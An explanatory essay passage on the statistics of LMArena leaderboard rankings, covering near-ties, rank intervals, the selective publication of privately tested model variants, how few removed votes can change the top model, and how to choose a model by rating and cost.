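The first two are effectively tied, since a rough test of the gap between them gives p ≈ 0.5. The leader also has the fewest votes of the five and the widest interval. A noisy rating is more likely to end up at the top or bottom of a ranking, so new models are more likely to reach the top by luck.

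Arena lists Meta's model as a possible number one because its interval just touches that of the second model. The same rough test puts it behind the second model with p ≈ 0.006, so it's probably not the best. Arena's ranges of possible ranks can also be too narrow, because they come from separate 95% intervals. With 427 models on the leaderboard, about 21 of those intervals would miss the true rating on average. The rank intervals in the made-up example are all correct together 95% of the time, but Arena's ranges don't have that guarantee.

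Until November 2025, LMArena's leaderboard gave only each model's best possible rank. This favoured models with uncertain ratings, such as new ones, so the leaderboard now orders models by rating and gives the range of possible ranks beside each one.

### Private testing of many variants

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under anonymous names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025 and found that a few large companies had used this option heavily. In early 2025, Google tested ten private variants, and Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including the leaderboard for image tasks. A developer could publish the variant with the best score, while the other scores stayed private.

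This is the same bias as in the top score of ten equal models. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of their own model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated testing many variants, but the paper is inconsistent about the gain, giving about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

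LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It points out that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and estimates the real gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. It adds that the two copies' intervals overlap, as they should for identical models. LMArena also says that it has let every developer test private variants since March 2024, and that large companies submit more because they build more models.

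LMArena's figure of 11 points is about what luck alone would produce. Ratings based on about 3,000 votes have intervals of roughly ±11 points, so the standard error is about 5.5. The top-rated of 50 equally good variants is on average 2.25 standard errors, or about 12 points, above its true rating. With 27 variants, the gap is about 11 points. To get a gain of 50 or 100 points, Singh and colleagues had to assume that scores vary far more, as they would if the variants differed in quality. In that case, much of the gain is real, because the developer has found a variant that Arena's visitors prefer.

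Even 11 points matter at the top of the table, where they would have lifted the ninth-place model to fourth in mid-November 2026. The reply about overlapping intervals also misses the main point of the experiment with the identical copies. The two scores aren't significantly different (p ≈ 0.3), but with that much noise, a developer who could submit two copies and publish the higher score would gain about 6 points on average. The software developer Simon Willison criticised an earlier reply from LMArena for skipping over the incentive to submit dozens of models and publish only the best score, which also hides useful information about how well a developer's other models did.

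Singh and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, because several of them work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. They disclose this in the paper. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena, while 83 models with publicly available weights had together received 30%. They found that training on such data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test designed to resemble Arena. LMArena objects that this test has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge instead of people.

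Arena's remedy is a version of the fresh test set. Under a policy dated April 2026, any developer may test several variants, and Arena marks a new model's score as preliminary until the model has collected enough votes after its release (Arena, 2026). How well this works depends on whether the rating still includes the votes from before the release. If it combines 3,000 of those votes, biased by 11 points, with 2,000 unbiased votes from afterwards, the rating is still biased by nearly 7 points, whereas a rating based only on the new votes would be unbiased.

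### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how many votes someone would have to remove to change a leaderboard's top model. Trying every combination of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed the votes that mattered most and recalculated all the ratings. They confirmed every ranking change they report with this recalculation. The method can miss smaller sets of votes that would also change the top model, so the number needed may be lower than they found.

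Removing two votes from an early Chatbot Arena dataset moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a model ranked 43rd or lower. Such upsets have a large effect on ratings under the Bradley–Terry model. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a loss pulls its rating down nine times as hard as a win pushes it up.

| Source of the ranking | Votes or matches removed to change first place | Share of the total |
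|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (building websites) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers from web searches) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| Professional tennis matches | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, judged by experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

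Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more stable because it uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges. But it also compares only six models, and a small group is less likely to have two nearly tied for first place. The data don't separate these explanations. Basketball rankings are nearly as fragile as Chatbot Arena's, so the problem is not limited to language models or careless voters.

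These figures describe the worst case, in which someone removes exactly the votes that matter most. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The result for Chatbot Arena mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied, which a confidence interval for the gap between them would also have shown.

The check is more informative when a lead is significant. Suppose two models meet 100,000 times and A wins 50,500 of the votes. The p-value is about 0.002, but removing 1,000 of A's wins, or 1% of the votes, would erase the lead. With a million votes and the same share of wins, the p-value would fall to about 10⁻²³, but removing 10,000 of A's wins, still 1% of the votes, would again erase the lead.

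### Choosing a model without claiming it is the best

Someone who needs a model today has to pick one, even if the evidence doesn't show which is best. If models A to F in the made-up example cost the same and the user knows nothing else about them, A is the right choice. If all true differences between the models seemed equally plausible beforehand, there is a 73% chance that A is better than B, and if B is better, it is probably only slightly better. Choosing A loses less than 0.2 points on average, compared with always knowing which model is best. Waiting for a significant difference would make sense only if more testing were cheap or if 0.2 points mattered a great deal.

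If all the models are equally good, choosing the top scorer does no harm, but that model will probably do somewhat worse in practice than on the leaderboard, because its score is too high.

The top scorer isn't always the best choice when some scores are noisier than others. The two Google models at the top of Arena have ratings of 1526 ± 10 and 1522 ± 5. If a user expects the leading models' true ratings to be spread around 1,500 with a standard deviation of 10 points, combining this expectation with the votes lowers both estimates to about 1,521, the noisier one by more. The first model's 4-point lead is then no reason to prefer it.

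The best choice of model can also depend on price. On 22 November 2026, Arena put the median cost per task at 5 cents for Gemini 4 Carbon and 1 cent for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which was rated 46 points lower. At that gap, people would prefer the more expensive model's answer about 57% of the time. The difference is large enough to be statistically clear, but many users would still choose the cheaper model. Anyone already using a leading model also has to consider whether another is better by enough to justify switching, and a superiority margin is more useful for that than a ranking.

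Publicly claiming that a model is the best requires stronger evidence than privately choosing one, because other people will rely on the claim. A user choosing a model can go by its position by rating, which LMArena describes as the best current estimate of its true rank. For a public claim, the range of possible ranks is more relevant. A developer can say without a significance test that its model has the highest rating on Arena, but calling the model the best requires a significant lead over every rival, preferably measured on votes that weren't used to choose which variant to release.
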